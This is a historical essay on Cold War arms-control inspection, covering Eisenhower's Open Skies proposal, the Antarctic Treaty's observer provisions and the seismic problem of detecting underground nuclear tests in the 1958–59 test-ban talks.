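Eisenhower spoke the next afternoon. According to the State Department's *Telegram From the Delegation at the Geneva Conference*, he proposed that the two countries give each other a complete blueprint of their military establishments, "from one end of our countries to the other". Each would then provide facilities for aerial photography to the other, which could take as many pictures as it liked and study them at home. The blueprints were plans and locations of bases. Stassen confirmed a week later that they did not include nuclear weapon designs. Eisenhower called the exchange only a beginning. The United States would reduce its armaments once an inspection system had proved itself, to the extent that the system could guarantee the results.

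In August the Americans outlined the details. Each country would use its own aircraft, and every flight would carry a representative of the country it flew over. Observers on the ground would check the blueprints and watch key points, an idea the Americans took from the Soviet plan of May.

Bulganin, who was chairing, responded politely and promised to study the idea. Bohlen (1955), in *Memorandum of the Conversation at the Buffet*, calls Khrushchev's reaction at six o'clock that evening "100 percent negative". Khrushchev said that the exchange would only let each intelligence service confirm the fragments it already had, while armaments stayed the same or even grew. In his memoirs, which Boulden quotes, Eisenhower recalled Khrushchev calling the proposal a "bald espionage plot". Eisenhower also raised it with Marshal Zhukov, who had commanded Soviet armies against Germany, and suggested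 that Zhukov would have paid a great many rubles during the war for good photographs of the enemy's positions. Zhukov agreed that this was true in wartime.

On 5 August Bulganin told the Supreme Soviet that aerial photography would achieve little, because both countries were so large that either could conceal anything. He wrote to Eisenhower on 19 September that he had no objection in principle to exchanging military information, but that all states should submit it to an international control body. He also pointed out that the American plan did not cover American forces and bases in other countries, so Soviet inspectors could not have photographed the American airfields in Britain.

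That was a fair objection, and Washington met it. On 7 October the Americans offered to extend the flights to other countries, including those with American bases, and a few days later Eisenhower told Bulganin that he would accept the Soviet ground posts alongside his own plan. Vyacheslav Molotov, the foreign minister, still complained that autumn that the plan had no ground posts, according to the State Department's *Telegram From the Delegation at the Foreign Ministers Meetings*. He would consider aerial photography only in the last stage of a disarmament programme. Bulganin refused again in a letter of 1 February 1956. The Americans had conceded the smaller points, and this changed nothing. The real Soviet objections were therefore probably the two Khrushchev had made at the buffet, that the plan was a way of spying and that nobody would disarm under it.

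### What the photographs would have shown

Soviet leaders had good reason to fear the photographs. Together with the blueprints, they would have given American planners the target data they lacked. They would also have shown how few long-range bombers, and later missiles, the Soviet Union had, making it much harder for Khrushchev to bluff.

A photograph of a Soviet bomber base that showed aircraft parked in rows, with no fuel trucks beside them, could have let an American analyst report that no attack was coming that day. The same photograph would have shown an American bomber crew where the runway was. Political scientists call this the transparency-security trade-off. Access wide enough to reveal cheating may also reveal what an enemy could exploit. Choosing cameras carefully would not have solved the problem, because the location of a base was useful to both the analyst and the bomber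 crew.

American intelligence officers ran into the same overlap when they began to plan. Their papers from August and September 1955 are in the CIA's *Glossary of Intelligence Terms* (1955), a released file whose title describes only its first pages. Their draft list of places to watch for warning of a surprise attack began with the bases from which Soviet aircraft could attack the United States. An air force planning to strike first would want the same list, though nothing in these papers suggests that the officers had that in mind.

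Bulganin's argument about concealment and Khrushchev's charge of espionage could both be right, though they seem contradictory, because aerial photographs could reveal some military assets and miss others. A two-mile runway is much harder to hide than a nuclear warhead. Open Skies could therefore have exposed the Soviet forces most vulnerable to attack and still missed the weapons that inspectors most needed to find.

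Soviet flights over the more open United States would have revealed less than American flights over the Soviet Union, but some Americans were nervous anyway. Senator William Knowland worried that hundreds of Soviet planes, supposedly on peaceful reconnaissance, could drop nuclear bombs at once. Dulles explained that the number of aircraft would probably be small.

### Strips and zones

Over the next three years the two sides tried to agree on smaller areas.

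| Date | Proposed by | Area open to inspection | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 1956 | United States | A test strip of 20,000 to 30,000 square miles in each country, without sensitive bases | Soviet refusal |
| November 1956 | Soviet Union | 800 km on each side of the line between the alliances in Europe | American counter-offer |
| 9 April 1957 | United States | Europe between 5° and 30° east, north of 45°; Alaska and part of the Soviet Far East | Soviet agreement in principle, with new boundaries |
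| 30 April 1957 | Soviet Union | A European zone further west; about 7 million square km each of Soviet and American territory | Western counter-offer |
| August 1957 | Four Western states | All of the United States, Canada and the Soviet Union, or only their Arctic territory and that of Denmark and Norway; plus a European zone | Soviet refusal |
| April 1958 | United States | The Arctic and nearby parts of the North Pacific | Soviet veto in the Security Council |

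Andrei Gromyko dismissed the test strip proposed in 1956 because it involved control without disarmament. A week after the Americans suggested the strip, the Soviet Union had made an offer on conventional forces, which Clemens and Griffiths think most commentators of the time overlooked. Inspectors would arrive a month before the first cuts and have unlimited access to military units, bases and arms factories. This went well beyond fixed posts and beyond checking only what states destroyed. However, the offer did not cover the production of nuclear weapons, and it left the details to a further agreement.

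The zone proposals failed mostly because of disagreement over boundaries. Bulganin's zone reached 800 km from the middle of the border between the two Germanys, roughly to the Soviet frontier in the east and London in the west, so he was offering to open Poland and East Germany in return for most of NATO's front line. The American zone ran from about the longitude of Amsterdam to just short of Leningrad and Kiev, so it included the Baltic republics and left out Britain and most of France. Each government proposed a zone that exposed more of the other side. Washington also worried that any zone centred on the dividing line would help make the division of Germany permanent.

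American officials also disagreed among themselves. Dulles sided with the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who thought the zones Stassen proposed favoured the Soviet Union in military and industrial value. He also warned that members of Congress from the West Coast would object to Soviet inspection of their states while the rest of the country stayed closed.

The Western offer of August 1957 combined inspection with a first stage of disarmament, which answered part of the Soviet complaint. But the Western governments declared all its provisions inseparable, so Moscow couldn't accept the flights without everything else. The Soviet government replied that the whole offer was a trick and that flights over empty Arctic territory would produce no useful information. When the Soviet Union protested to the Security Council the following April about American bombers flying towards it across the Arctic, the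 United States responded by proposing inspection of the region. Ten of the Council's eleven members voted in favour on 2 May 1958, but the Soviet Union vetoed the resolution.

In November 1958 experts from ten countries met to discuss surprise attack. The Western experts wanted to study inspection techniques, while the Soviet side wanted to link any technique to actual disarmament. Under the Soviet proposals, each country would fly the aircraft that photographed its own territory, with observers from the other side on board, and a joint centre would study the film. The host would therefore have known exactly what its rivals had seen. The proposals might have been a basis for bargaining, but the conference stopped in December and never resumed.

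### Photographs without permission

By then the United States was taking its own photographs. The U-2 spy plane, under development when Eisenhower spoke at Geneva, began flying over the Soviet Union in July 1956. It flew at 70,000 feet, and American officials hoped Soviet radar would not detect it. According to the U.S. State Department, the radar did detect it, but Moscow gained nothing by complaining publicly while it couldn't shoot the aircraft down.

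Eisenhower approved each U-2 flight himself. On 1 May 1960 a Soviet missile brought down one of the planes, which wrecked the Paris summit and its discussion of a test ban. Eisenhower said the flights were necessary for national defence because there was no Open Skies agreement. Satellites soon replaced the planes. Boulden notes that satellite pictures were not a perfect substitute for aerial ones, but that governments soon accepted them because satellites did not enter any country's airspace.

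Through remote detection, the United States obtained much of what it had asked for at Geneva without letting the Soviets photograph American territory. It did not get the blueprints or the observers on the ground. Remote detection also did not reassure both sides, which was the purpose Eisenhower had stressed in his speech. American officials could see from U-2 photographs that no attack was coming, but Soviet leaders learned from the flights only that the Americans had found their bases.

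Once it had these pictures, the American government had less to gain from an agreement on flights. Ballistic missiles further reduced the value of an agreement, because they cut warning time and experts believed their launch sites would be easy to hide from aircraft. President Bush revived the idea in 1989, proposing flights over the countries of both alliances, and FAS's *Open Skies* records that 24 states signed a treaty in March 1992. The treaty set a yearly quota of flights and let every member see the results. By then, satellites had been photographing Soviet and later Russian territory for three decades, so aircraft threatened its secrecy much less than they had in 1955.

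### Did Washington want a refusal?

The day after Eisenhower proposed Open Skies at Geneva, Khrushchev hinted that it was propaganda, remarking in Eisenhower's presence that there were always people who made proposals knowing that others would turn them down. Some American documents support him. Henry Cabot Lodge, the American ambassador to the UN, told Stassen that the aerial plan had won the United States a "position of unprecedented advantage" and that the delegation should "worry" it "like a dog with a bone" (Lodge 1955, *Letter From the Representative at the United Nations (Lodge)*). He also wanted to stop the allies from backing away or the Russians from changing the subject. The Quantico panel had designed its test so that a refusal would be useful.

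But Lodge also thought that pressure from world opinion would eventually make the Soviet Union agree. The secret record of the National Security Council meeting on 28 July is better evidence of what the President wanted, since nobody there needed to impress Moscow. Eisenhower told the council that he had looked Khrushchev in the eye and said, "Take me up on my proposal." Dulles urged his colleagues not to treat the plan as a propaganda stunt and suggested sending Moscow a detailed note. Eisenhower was ready to accept some of the Soviet inspection proposals to save his own.

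The intelligence officers planned on the assumption that the Soviet Union would accept, but they would have needed to assume this whatever they expected. Stassen's preparations do suggest that the proposal was more than a gesture. He set up eight task forces, on subjects from steel to communications, and gave them until 15 October to finish their parts of an inspection system.

The claim that Open Skies was a cover for the U-2 is weaker still. Boulden finds no evidence that Eisenhower proposed it to legalise flights he already intended to order, although an agreement would have made them more acceptable.

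Eisenhower probably meant his offer, and his advisers had little reason to object, because the United States stood to gain from either answer. It would learn where Soviet forces were if Moscow accepted, and Moscow would look to the rest of the world like the side with something to hide if it refused. The administration did not offer to reduce arms along with the flights in 1955. Stassen told the National Security Council in January 1956 that no disarmament agreement was better than one that left the Soviet Union closed, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 274th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1956). A month earlier he had told Dulles that substantial disarmament was not in the American interest. Khrushchev might have refused a better bargain too, since he had real weaknesses to conceal, but he was right that this one would have opened Soviet territory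 without removing any American bombers.

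## Why was inspection accepted in Antarctica in 1959?

On 1 December 1959 the Soviet Union signed a treaty that let foreign observers enter any Soviet station in Antarctica at any time. Nineteen months earlier it had vetoed an American plan for inspecting the Arctic, and its delegates at the test-ban talks in Geneva were still resisting inspection on Soviet soil.

Twelve governments signed the Antarctic Treaty. According to the Secretariat of the Antarctic Treaty (2023), seven of them claimed parts of the continent: Argentina, Australia, Britain, Chile, France, New Zealand and Norway. Some of these claims overlapped. The United States and the Soviet Union made no claims but said they had grounds to. The other signatories were Belgium, Japan and South Africa. All twelve had taken part in the International Geophysical Year, a programme of scientific exchange among 67 countries in 1957 and 1958.

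### What observers may do

Article I of the treaty bans "any measures of a military nature", such as bases, manoeuvres and weapons tests, though armed forces may help with research. Article V bans all nuclear explosions and the dumping of radioactive waste. If the main parties all join a wider agreement on nuclear energy, its rules apply instead.

Article VII of the Antarctic Treaty gives observers "complete freedom of access at any time to any or all areas of Antarctica", in the text published by the United Nations. They may inspect stations and equipment, and any ship or aircraft that is loading or unloading there. Governments may also observe any part of the continent from the air. The host has no right to refuse a visit and, unlike under Open Skies, no right to put its own officer on the plane.

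Under the treaty (UK Foreign Office, 1961), each government appoints its own nationals as observers and sends their names to the others. The treaty created no international inspectorate, and no council where a government could veto a visit or a finding. An Australian observer who found a missile launcher at a Soviet station would have reported it to the Australian government, which would have decided what to do.

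The treaty also sets no punishments, so the delegates avoided the argument that had occupied Baruch and Gromyko. The Americans wanted the International Court of Justice to have compulsory authority over disputes, but treated this as a point they might concede. Under the final text, a dispute goes to the Court only if every government involved agrees.

Governments must also announce their expeditions, their stations and any military personnel or equipment in advance, so observers can check what they find against what was declared. But the treaty does not affect rights on the high seas, as Washington wanted, so a warship that sailed past the ice without landing anything was not subject to inspection.

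### Negotiating the clause

In early 1958 American officials disagreed about whether to include the Soviet Union in an Antarctic treaty. *Cold Calculations*, a history of the negotiations that draws on several countries' archives, describes the Joint Chiefs of Staff urging the government to claim as much territory as it could. Paul Daniels, the State Department's adviser on Antarctica, wanted a demilitarised continent with the Soviets as partners, and Dulles sided with him. Robert Cutler, a former national security adviser, said the Defense Department had agreed only because it expected "a great propaganda gain". The United States invited the other eleven governments in May 1958, and all of them accepted.

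The American draft of November 1958 provided for observers, but at first it was unclear whether the Soviet Union would accept them. In January 1959 the United States invited the other countries to exchange observers with its Antarctic expedition, mainly to coordinate research. Most accepted, but the Soviet Union declined after hinting that it would agree. The New Zealand Press Association's *United States Proposal* described the reason as unknown.

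The Soviet position was much clearer by the spring. On 28 April Daniels and Yuri Filippov, a diplomat at the Soviet embassy, agreed that the treaty might drop any limit on the number of observers. On 11 May the ambassador, Mikhail Menshikov, invited Daniels to lunch. According to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of a Conversation, Soviet Embassy, Washington, May 11, 1959* (1959), Menshikov did not "at this time foresee any major difficulties" over the observers. After two more meetings that week, Daniels concluded that the two governments disagreed only about who could join the treaty and how to settle disputes.

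Daniels wrote that record himself, but what happened at the conference supports it. The American delegates had instructions to sign only if the treaty contained "an effective right of inspection", which the U.S. State Department's *Position Paper Prepared in the Department of State* lists second among its essential conditions, so a firm Soviet objection would have stopped the treaty. The American papers from the conference show little sign of one. In the U.S. State Department's *Index* to its published documents, the entry for inspection and control of Antarctica lists one page from the conference itself, while the entry for the Soviet position on nuclear matters there lists nineteen. The index covers only the documents that the editors chose to print, but the difference is large.

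### What the delegates argued about instead

Inspection could have been awkward for the seven countries that claimed territory in Antarctica. If Soviet observers could freely enter a station in the Australian sector, Moscow might later argue that Australia had never really controlled the area. Article IV dealt with this by providing that nothing done under the treaty would strengthen or weaken any country's claim.

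On the second day of the conference, the French delegate produced a version of that article without the paragraph saying that signing the treaty did not mean recognising other countries' claims. The Americans replied that they considered the paragraph essential, according to a report to Washington by Herman Phleger, who led their delegation and chaired the conference (Phleger 1959, *Memorandum From the Head of the U.S. Delegation*).

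Legal jurisdiction raised a similar problem. If an American observer had assaulted somebody in the sector Chile claimed, Chile would have wanted to try him, but the United States did not recognize the claim. The delegates agreed that observers and exchanged scientists would answer only to their own country's courts, but did not settle the matter for everybody else. In July 1962 the British brought a modest proposal on jurisdiction to a meeting in Buenos Aires, and withdrew it "at the first rumblings of Chilean opposition", according to the U.S. State Department's *Report on the Second Consultative Meeting Under the Antarctic Treaty*.

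The Soviet Union wanted other countries to be able to join the treaty. The United States was determined to keep out Communist governments that it did not recognise, above all China's. The final text admits any member of the United Nations, and others only if all the governments with a vote in treaty meetings agree. The People's Republic of China did not take China's seat at the United Nations until 1971, so before then it could not join without American consent.

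The last and hardest dispute was over nuclear explosions. All twelve governments accepted from the start that Article I ruled out weapons tests. On 19 October Argentina asked for a ban on all nuclear explosions because it feared fallout. Phleger resisted, since some American scientists hoped to use "peaceful" explosions to dig harbours or study the earth's crust. Argentina and Australia then proposed to allow peaceful explosions after consultation.

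The Soviet delegates would accept a complete ban or no article at all. They said that the exception the United States wanted for peaceful explosions would "complicate the problem of inspection" (Phleger, *Memorandum From the Head of the Delegation to the Conference on Antarctica*). They had a point, because nobody could tell a peaceful explosion from a weapons test. So in this dispute the Soviet Union was asking for the rule that was easier to check.

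Moscow changed its position several times in November, once proposing that peaceful explosions should need every government's consent, which would have given each a veto. Phleger was visibly angry, though the State Department let him accept the proposal. By the end of the month he had accepted a complete ban "solely for the sake of obtaining a treaty". State Department officials had also realised by then that the Atomic Energy Commission had never shown any special interest in setting off explosions in Antarctica.

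### Why the Soviet Union could accept

Improved relations in the autumn of 1959 probably helped the conference to finish, but the Soviet Union seems to have been open to inspection before then. Khrushchev visited the United States in September, and the British delegate, Esler Dening, wrote that the Russians had shown a degree of "tolerance and cooperation" that must be rare at international conferences. But Menshikov had already told Daniels in May that he expected no major difficulty over inspection.

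The International Geophysical Year explains more, because it brought the twelve countries together and led the claimants to set their quarrels aside for eighteen months. American officials feared a rush of new claims when it ended, which made them keener on a treaty. Soviet scientists also took part in the programme at home, but this did not lead their government to open Soviet territory to inspectors. In January 1959 Moscow refused an exchange of observers that Washington presented as scientific cooperation.

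It mattered more that nobody had weapons in Antarctica. No government had to give any up or show where its remaining weapons were. The 1961 dispute between McCloy and Zorin over whether inspectors should count the forces each side kept could not have arisen there. Any missile launcher on the continent would have been a violation, much as any national uranium mine would have been under the Acheson-Lilienthal plan.

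Some people had considered using Antarctica for weapons. In 1954 Walter Sullivan, the science editor of the New York Times, discussed its advantages as a nuclear test site, including that Soviet air sampling might miss the explosions. Phleger later recalled that missiles with a range of 2,500 miles could have threatened South America, southern Africa, Australia and New Zealand from Antarctic bases. But such missiles could not have reached Washington or Moscow, and the superpowers were building others that could reach each other from their own territory. A secret Antarctic base would also have needed supply ships, which observers could board as they unloaded.

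Cheating therefore offered the two largest powers very little, and they agreed to the ban before either had built anything there that it wanted to protect. (Some of the case for setting limits on AI early rests on the same point.)

The bargain was also easier because inspection in Antarctica would expose both sides about equally, which Open Skies would not have done. A Soviet station there contained about as much of military interest as an American one. If anything, the Americans had more to hide, because their navy supplied their stations and its ships carried classified papers. When the Navy asked in October 1961 what foreign observers could read, George Owen, the State Department's special assistant for Antarctica, proposed that they examine documents only far enough "to ascertain that they are papers" (Owen 1961, *Memorandum From the Special Assistant for Antarctica*). He also wanted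 ships and stations to keep as few classified documents as possible.

The transparency-security trade-off therefore existed even in Antarctica, but it was easy to manage there. The secrets had nothing to do with what the treaty banned, so the Navy could leave most of them at home. An air force that opened its bomber bases to inspectors could not have kept their locations secret.

Inspection in Antarctica also exposed no one's home territory, which was probably just as important. Observers who visited every Soviet station there would have learned nothing about where to aim a bomb in the Soviet Union. American officials also thought the continent's isolation limited what they were giving up. By mid-November, the State Department had concluded that a nuclear ban on an uninhabited continent would not affect nuclear weapons in populated places.

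Like Antarctica, the Arctic was cold and almost empty, and scientists worked there. Moscow still refused to allow photographs of it, though Gromyko said they would show only "ice, snow and polar bears". An empty landscape was evidently not enough to make inspection acceptable. The proposed Arctic zone contained Soviet territory, including places where the Soviet Union tested nuclear weapons. The comparison can't show whether Moscow cared more about its territory or its weapons, because the zone contained both.

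### How governments have used the right

The treaty came into force on 23 June 1961. New Zealand, Australia and Britain carried out the first inspections in 1963, all of them at American stations. In January 1964 the United States sent two groups. One visited Argentine, Chilean and British stations, and the other visited French, New Zealand and Soviet ones with an interpreter, according to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note*. Argentina inspected an American station in 1965 and 1966. At the end of 1966 the New Zealand newspaper The Press, in *New U.S. Observers For Antarctica* (1966), reported that American officials said inspectors had found no irregularities and expected none. Its list of countries that had carried out inspections did not include the Soviet Union.

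Governments have used the right to inspect steadily but not often. Australia has carried out 12 inspections since 1963, most recently in December 2023, according to the Australian Antarctic Program's *Treaty inspections*. The United States carried out its fifteenth in February 2020, its first since 2012, HSToday reported. Together the two countries have made 27 inspections in sixty years. The number of inspections is a crude measure of coverage because their size varies. One may cover two stations and a ship, while a joint British, Peruvian and Australian team once visited 14 working stations and 13 closed or historic sites. Today 29 of the treaty's 57 parties have the right to inspect.

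Coverage is uneven. Australian reports from 2020 and 2023 give the dates of earlier visits to several stations.

| Station and operator | Australian visit | Previous inspection on the ground |
|---|---|---|
| Molodezhnaya (Russia) | January–February 2020 | 1983 |
| Jang Bogo (South Korea) | January 2020 | None |
| Inexpressible Island (China) | January 2020 | None |
| Taishan (China) | January 2020 | None |
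| Mountain Evening (Belarus) | January 2020 | None |
| Dumont d'Urville (France) | December 2023 | 1995 |
| Robert Guillard (France and Italy) | December 2023 | None |

Molodezhnaya, once the largest Soviet station in Antarctica, went 37 years without inspectors setting foot there, although Australians flew over it in 2010. By contrast, Jang Bogo and Inexpressible Island, coastal stations that ships can reach, were first inspected in January 2020 and again, by the Americans, about five weeks later. ABC News, in *China's Antarctic bases within Australia's claim are going unchecked*, pointed to Kunlun, a Chinese station opened in 2009 and one of the most isolated on the continent. A working paper for the Antarctic Treaty Consultative Meeting, the regular conference of the parties, listed the stations that nobody had inspected since the environmental rules of 1991 took effect and raised the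 question of whether governments should try to reach them.

Inspectors have found few problems. According to the Australian Antarctic Program's *Australian Antarctic Treaty Inspections 2020*, Australian inspectors that year received full access and answers to all their questions, and found a high level of compliance with the treaty and the environmental rules. The inspected governments could comment on the report before it went to all the parties.

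A good record from so few visits is weaker evidence than it seems. According to a white paper from Kobe University, inspectors usually give notice for safety reasons, although the treaty doesn't require it. A few days' warning might be enough to hide a small piece of military equipment, though not a missile base. The record also can't show whether inspection has deterred violations, because there is little sign that any government wanted to commit one.

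### Soviet territory in the same year

The treaty shows that the Soviet government did not oppose inspection on principle, because it accepted foreign observers in any number, at any time, with no veto over their visits.

We can learn little from the Antarctic Treaty about why the Soviet Union refused inspection at home. Soviet leaders may have feared what inspectors would see, in which case they could accept observers in Antarctica because they had nothing there to hide. Or they may not have wanted the agreements that inspection was meant to protect, and complained about inspectors to avoid saying so. This is also consistent with accepting observers in Antarctica, since they did want that treaty, which gave them an equal voice on a continent from which the US Joint Chiefs had hoped to exclude them. To choose between the two explanations, we would need a treaty that Moscow wanted and that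 also required inspectors on Soviet soil.

The American record is no better a guide to whether a state would accept inspection of its weapons work at home. The United States demanded inspection in Antarctica and accepted it for its own stations there, but it did not have to admit Soviet observers to its nuclear test site in Nevada or to a Lockheed workshop.

Soviet diplomats seem to have been careful about the precedent. According to the American report on the 1962 Buenos Aires meeting, they had so far avoided mentioning the inspection provisions, except when one delegate remarked that the exchange of information was a "political" subject connected with inspection. At the same meeting, the Soviet ambassador made a point of telling the Americans that the treaty should be an "example" to other agreements.

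## Could underground tests be told apart from earthquakes?

A comprehensive test ban came closest to being that treaty. The Soviet Union had been calling for an end to nuclear tests since 1955, and by 1958 the United States was ready to negotiate one if somebody could check it. Most kinds of test were easy to check, because instruments can record a nuclear explosion in the air or the ocean from thousands of kilometres away. But ground shaking is almost the only effect of a deep underground explosion that a distant observer can detect, and earthquakes cause it too. The American case for sending inspectors into the Soviet Union rested largely on the difficulty of telling the two apart.

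### Air, water and space

An explosion in the air sends out a pressure wave, scatters radioactive debris and gives off gamma rays that produce a radio pulse. Scoville's *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, an account for American intelligence officers, describes what experts from both sides agreed in the summer of 1958. They concluded that, with enough listening posts, the pressure wave alone would be enough to locate a one-kiloton explosion at heights up to 30 km, and perhaps 50 km. Ground posts would pick up debris 5 to 20 days later. An aircraft sent to roughly the right area could collect it within two to five days, and the fresher sample would fix the time and place of the explosion much more accurately. Under the ocean, sound from even a small explosion travels 10,000 km.

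These methods all produce false alarms. Meteors, volcanoes and undersea disturbances can make similar waves, and beyond about 1,000 km the radio pulse is hard to tell from lightning. Debris settles most doubtful cases, because none of these natural events produces freshly split uranium.

There is no air in space to carry a pressure wave from an explosion. The experts discussed satellites with gamma-ray and neutron detectors, and ways of spotting the flash or the disturbance in the upper atmosphere. But neither delegation showed any experience of detecting such explosions, and the experts recommended no method.

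As Brown and Bethe explain in *Concealment and Detection of Nuclear Tests Underground*, a well-buried bomb gives off no radio pulse and releases no debris, and any sound that escapes is too muffled to recognise. That leaves only the seismic signal. Engineers developed underground testing to deal with fallout, not to hide bombs. *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996), a technical history of the test-ban talks, quotes Gerald Johnson, who ran the tests for the Livermore weapons laboratory, on the delays fallout caused. In 1956 his teams had waited up to three weeks for winds that would keep local fallout acceptable, and burying the bomb removed the need to wait.

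### Detecting and identifying

Detecting a seismic event means picking its signal out of the background and locating its source, while identifying it means deciding whether it was an earthquake or an explosion. In *Memorandum From Lay to the NSC*, Lay told the National Security Council that the existing American system had a 90 to 100 percent chance of detecting an underground explosion of 10 kilotons or more, but could not identify it as nuclear.

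In 1958 the experts accepted only one method of telling explosions from earthquakes. It relied on the P-wave, the fastest seismic wave and so the first to reach a distant station. An explosion pushes the rock outwards on every side, so the ground should first move up at every station. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slip past each other, pushing the rock in some directions and pulling it in others, so at some stations the ground should first move down.

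A single clear downward movement proved that an event was an earthquake. Upward movements at five stations suggested a bomb but did not prove it. If the stations stood at random around an earthquake, and each had an even chance of recording an upward movement, all five would do so about once in 32 earthquakes. Scoville concluded that without a visit to the site nobody could positively identify even a large underground explosion, because the government responsible could always call it an earthquake.

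The method also needed a clear signal. A P-wave often starts as a slight trembling that is hard to separate from the background noise of wind, waves and traffic. A small explosion makes a weak signal, which weakens further with distance, at least over the first thousand kilometres or so. Stations therefore had to be close together for five of them to detect the first movement from a small bomb. So the number of control posts depended mainly on how small a bomb the negotiators wanted to detect.

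### One small shot and 170 posts

The experts had to make their calculations from a single underground nuclear explosion. On 19 September 1957 the United States fired a 1.7-kiloton device called Rainier in tuff, a soft volcanic rock, in Nevada. The Atomic Energy Commission first announced that instruments had detected it no more than 250 miles (400 km) away. After scientists protested, the commission changed the distance to 3,700 km because a station in Alaska had recorded the shot. Richards and Zavales found many other signals of about the same size in 24 hours of the Alaskan record. Someone who did not know when the bomb had gone off would have had little reason to pick out its signal. Worldwide, about ten earthquakes a day produce waves as strong as Rainier's.

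An American panel under the physicist Hans Bethe reported in April 1958 that 24 stations in the Soviet Union, with mobile inspection teams, could detect underground explosions down to one or two kilotons. The evidence for this was thin, since it came from one small underground test. Edward Teller, who opposed a ban, complained that the panel had ignored the possibility of deliberate cheating.

The Conference of Experts met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August 1958. Yevgeny Fedorov, the head of the Soviet delegation, proposed 100 to 110 control posts, spaced to detect the sound of explosions in the air, and relied on existing earthquake observatories to cover underground tests. The Western experts objected that a technician could swap a few wires in a seismograph and make an upward movement look like a downward one, so a government that ran its own stations could disguise its tests as earthquakes.

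Two young American physicists, Richard Latter and Harold Brown, calculated that it would take about 650 posts around the world to identify 90 percent of events equivalent to one kiloton or more, with five stations recording the first movement of each. William Penney, the head of the British delegation, suggested accepting a limit of five kilotons instead, which would cut the number of posts by about three quarters, to 160 to 170 on land and about ten ships.

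The conference recommended Penney's system. Each post would have about ten seismographs and about 30 specialists. The system would identify 90 percent of events equivalent to five kilotons or more. The rest, 20 a year by the Soviet estimate and 100 by the American one, would need investigation on the ground.

Scoville thought the Soviet delegation had made three political concessions. It agreed to debris-collecting flights over a country's territory, flown by that country with foreign observers on board. It accepted 15 to 20 control posts in the Soviet Union. It also accepted inspection in principle, though the experts left open whether a suspicious event would automatically lead to a visit. Many American delegates had arrived believing that Moscow wanted a ban it could evade. Scoville wrote that all the Western representatives he discussed it with had changed their minds, partly because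 the Soviet side had pressed for a system sensitive enough to detect one-kiloton bombs. A government planning to test in secret would have been content with a less sensitive system.

### What an inspector could find

The experts expected the network to locate an event to within about five miles, which left inspectors roughly 200 square kilometres to search. Any radioactive material would be sealed in a small volume of rock deep underground. Scoville expected a team to look first for signs of recent work, such as new shafts and tunnels, supply roads or instrument cables. These would be easier to spot in an empty desert than in a mining district, where they are normal. If the suspicion was strong and the location precise, the team might drill many hundreds of feet for a radioactive sample, which would be the only real proof.

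The Panel on Seismic Improvement (1959), a group of American scientists, pointed out that inspectors who quickly set up their own seismographs might also record aftershocks, which would help to show that the event had been an earthquake.

Inspectors could find a test only if they searched the right place. In December 1961 the United States set off a three-kiloton device called Gnome in New Mexico and compared the location that distant stations calculated with the real one. The real location was outside the 200 square kilometres that inspectors would have been allowed to search under a Soviet proposal. The stations also calculated a depth of about 130 km, when the real depth was about 350 metres. The same proposal counted anything deeper than 60 km as an earthquake, so no inspectors would have been sent. Seismic waves travel through the crust at different speeds in different regions, and analysts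 could correct for this only where they had measured the speeds, which Western analysts mostly had not done inside the Soviet Union.

### Hardtack II moves the limit to 20 kilotons

In October 1958, just before treaty negotiations began, the United States conducted a series of 37 tests called Hardtack II. Historians count seven or eight of them as underground, and Richards and Zavales regard only two of these as large enough to test the Geneva system: Logan, at 5 kilotons, and Blanca, at about 20.

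On 5 January 1959 the chief American delegate, James Wadsworth, told his Soviet counterpart, Semyon Tsarapkin, that new data made the problem much harder. Seismologists now thought that Rainier's signal had been about a third weaker than first calculated, because the seven best stations had given unusually strong readings. If a bomb of a given size made a weaker signal, it would resemble smaller earthquakes, which are much more common than large ones. The first movement also had to be three times as strong as the background noise to be readable, when the experts had assumed that twice was enough. According to Wadsworth, the 170 posts would identify 90 percent of events only above 20 kilotons, and keeping the five-kiloton limit would take far more posts.

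Carl Romney, an air force seismologist, told Congress how many earthquakes the Geneva system would fail to distinguish from a five-kiloton bomb. The estimates changed a great deal over the following years.

| When | What the estimate covered | Unidentified events a year |
|---|---|---|
| August 1958, Conference of Experts | 5 kilotons and above | 20 to 100 |
| Early 1959, Romney | 5 kilotons and above, worldwide | 700 to 3,000 |
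| Early 1959, Romney | 5 kilotons and above, Soviet Union and China | 100 to 500 |
| 1962, American research | Magnitude 4.75 and above, Soviet Union | 10 to 15 |
| Early 1970s, in hindsight | 5 kilotons and above, Soviet Union and China | About zero |

The 1962 figure counts only larger events than the other figures do, so it exaggerates the fall from 1959. Even so, Romney's estimate was badly wrong. Richards and Zavales trace the error to three numbers. He thought about 20,000 earthquakes a year reached magnitude 4, when the modern figure is about 7,500. He underestimated the network's ability to detect faint signals. He also underestimated how strong a signal a given bomb would make, especially in Soviet rock. Each mistake made the problem look worse, and the final estimate combined all three.

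James Killian, the President's science adviser, had meanwhile asked Lloyd Berkner to chair the Panel on Seismic Improvement, usually called the Berkner Panel. The panel was to improve the system without adding manned posts. It suggested using 100 seismographs at each post instead of 10, which would make signals about twice as clear against the noise. Placing an instrument several thousand feet down a hole might make them ten times as clear. Long, slow waves that travel along the earth's surface might make it possible to identify at least a quarter of the earthquakes equivalent to five kilotons or more.

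The panel's most ambitious suggestion was a network of unmanned stations 170 km apart in earthquake regions, about 35 for every manned post. The network would identify 98 percent of events equivalent to one kiloton. Each station would need a power supply, a clock, a radio transmitter and probably a visit every month or two. The panel thought the instruments would cost only ten to thirty thousand dollars a station, but the plan would have put hundreds of stations on Soviet soil if Moscow had accepted it.

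### Could a 300-kiloton bomb look like one kiloton?

At Teller's suggestion, scientists at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the American military, had been studying how to hide an underground test. Albert Latter proposed decoupling, which means setting off the bomb in a very large cavity.

A bomb packed tightly into rock crushes the rock around it and permanently pushes the rock beyond that outwards. At Rainier, the ground 110 metres from the bomb moved 15 centimetres. In a large enough cavity, the pressure is spread over so large an area of wall that it never exceeds the strength of the rock. The wall bends slightly and springs back, sending out much weaker waves. Latter calculated that the signal would be about 300 times weaker than that of a Rainier-type shot of the same size. If so, a 300-kiloton bomb, some twenty times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima,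 would shake the ground at a distant station about as much as a one-kiloton Rainier-type shot.

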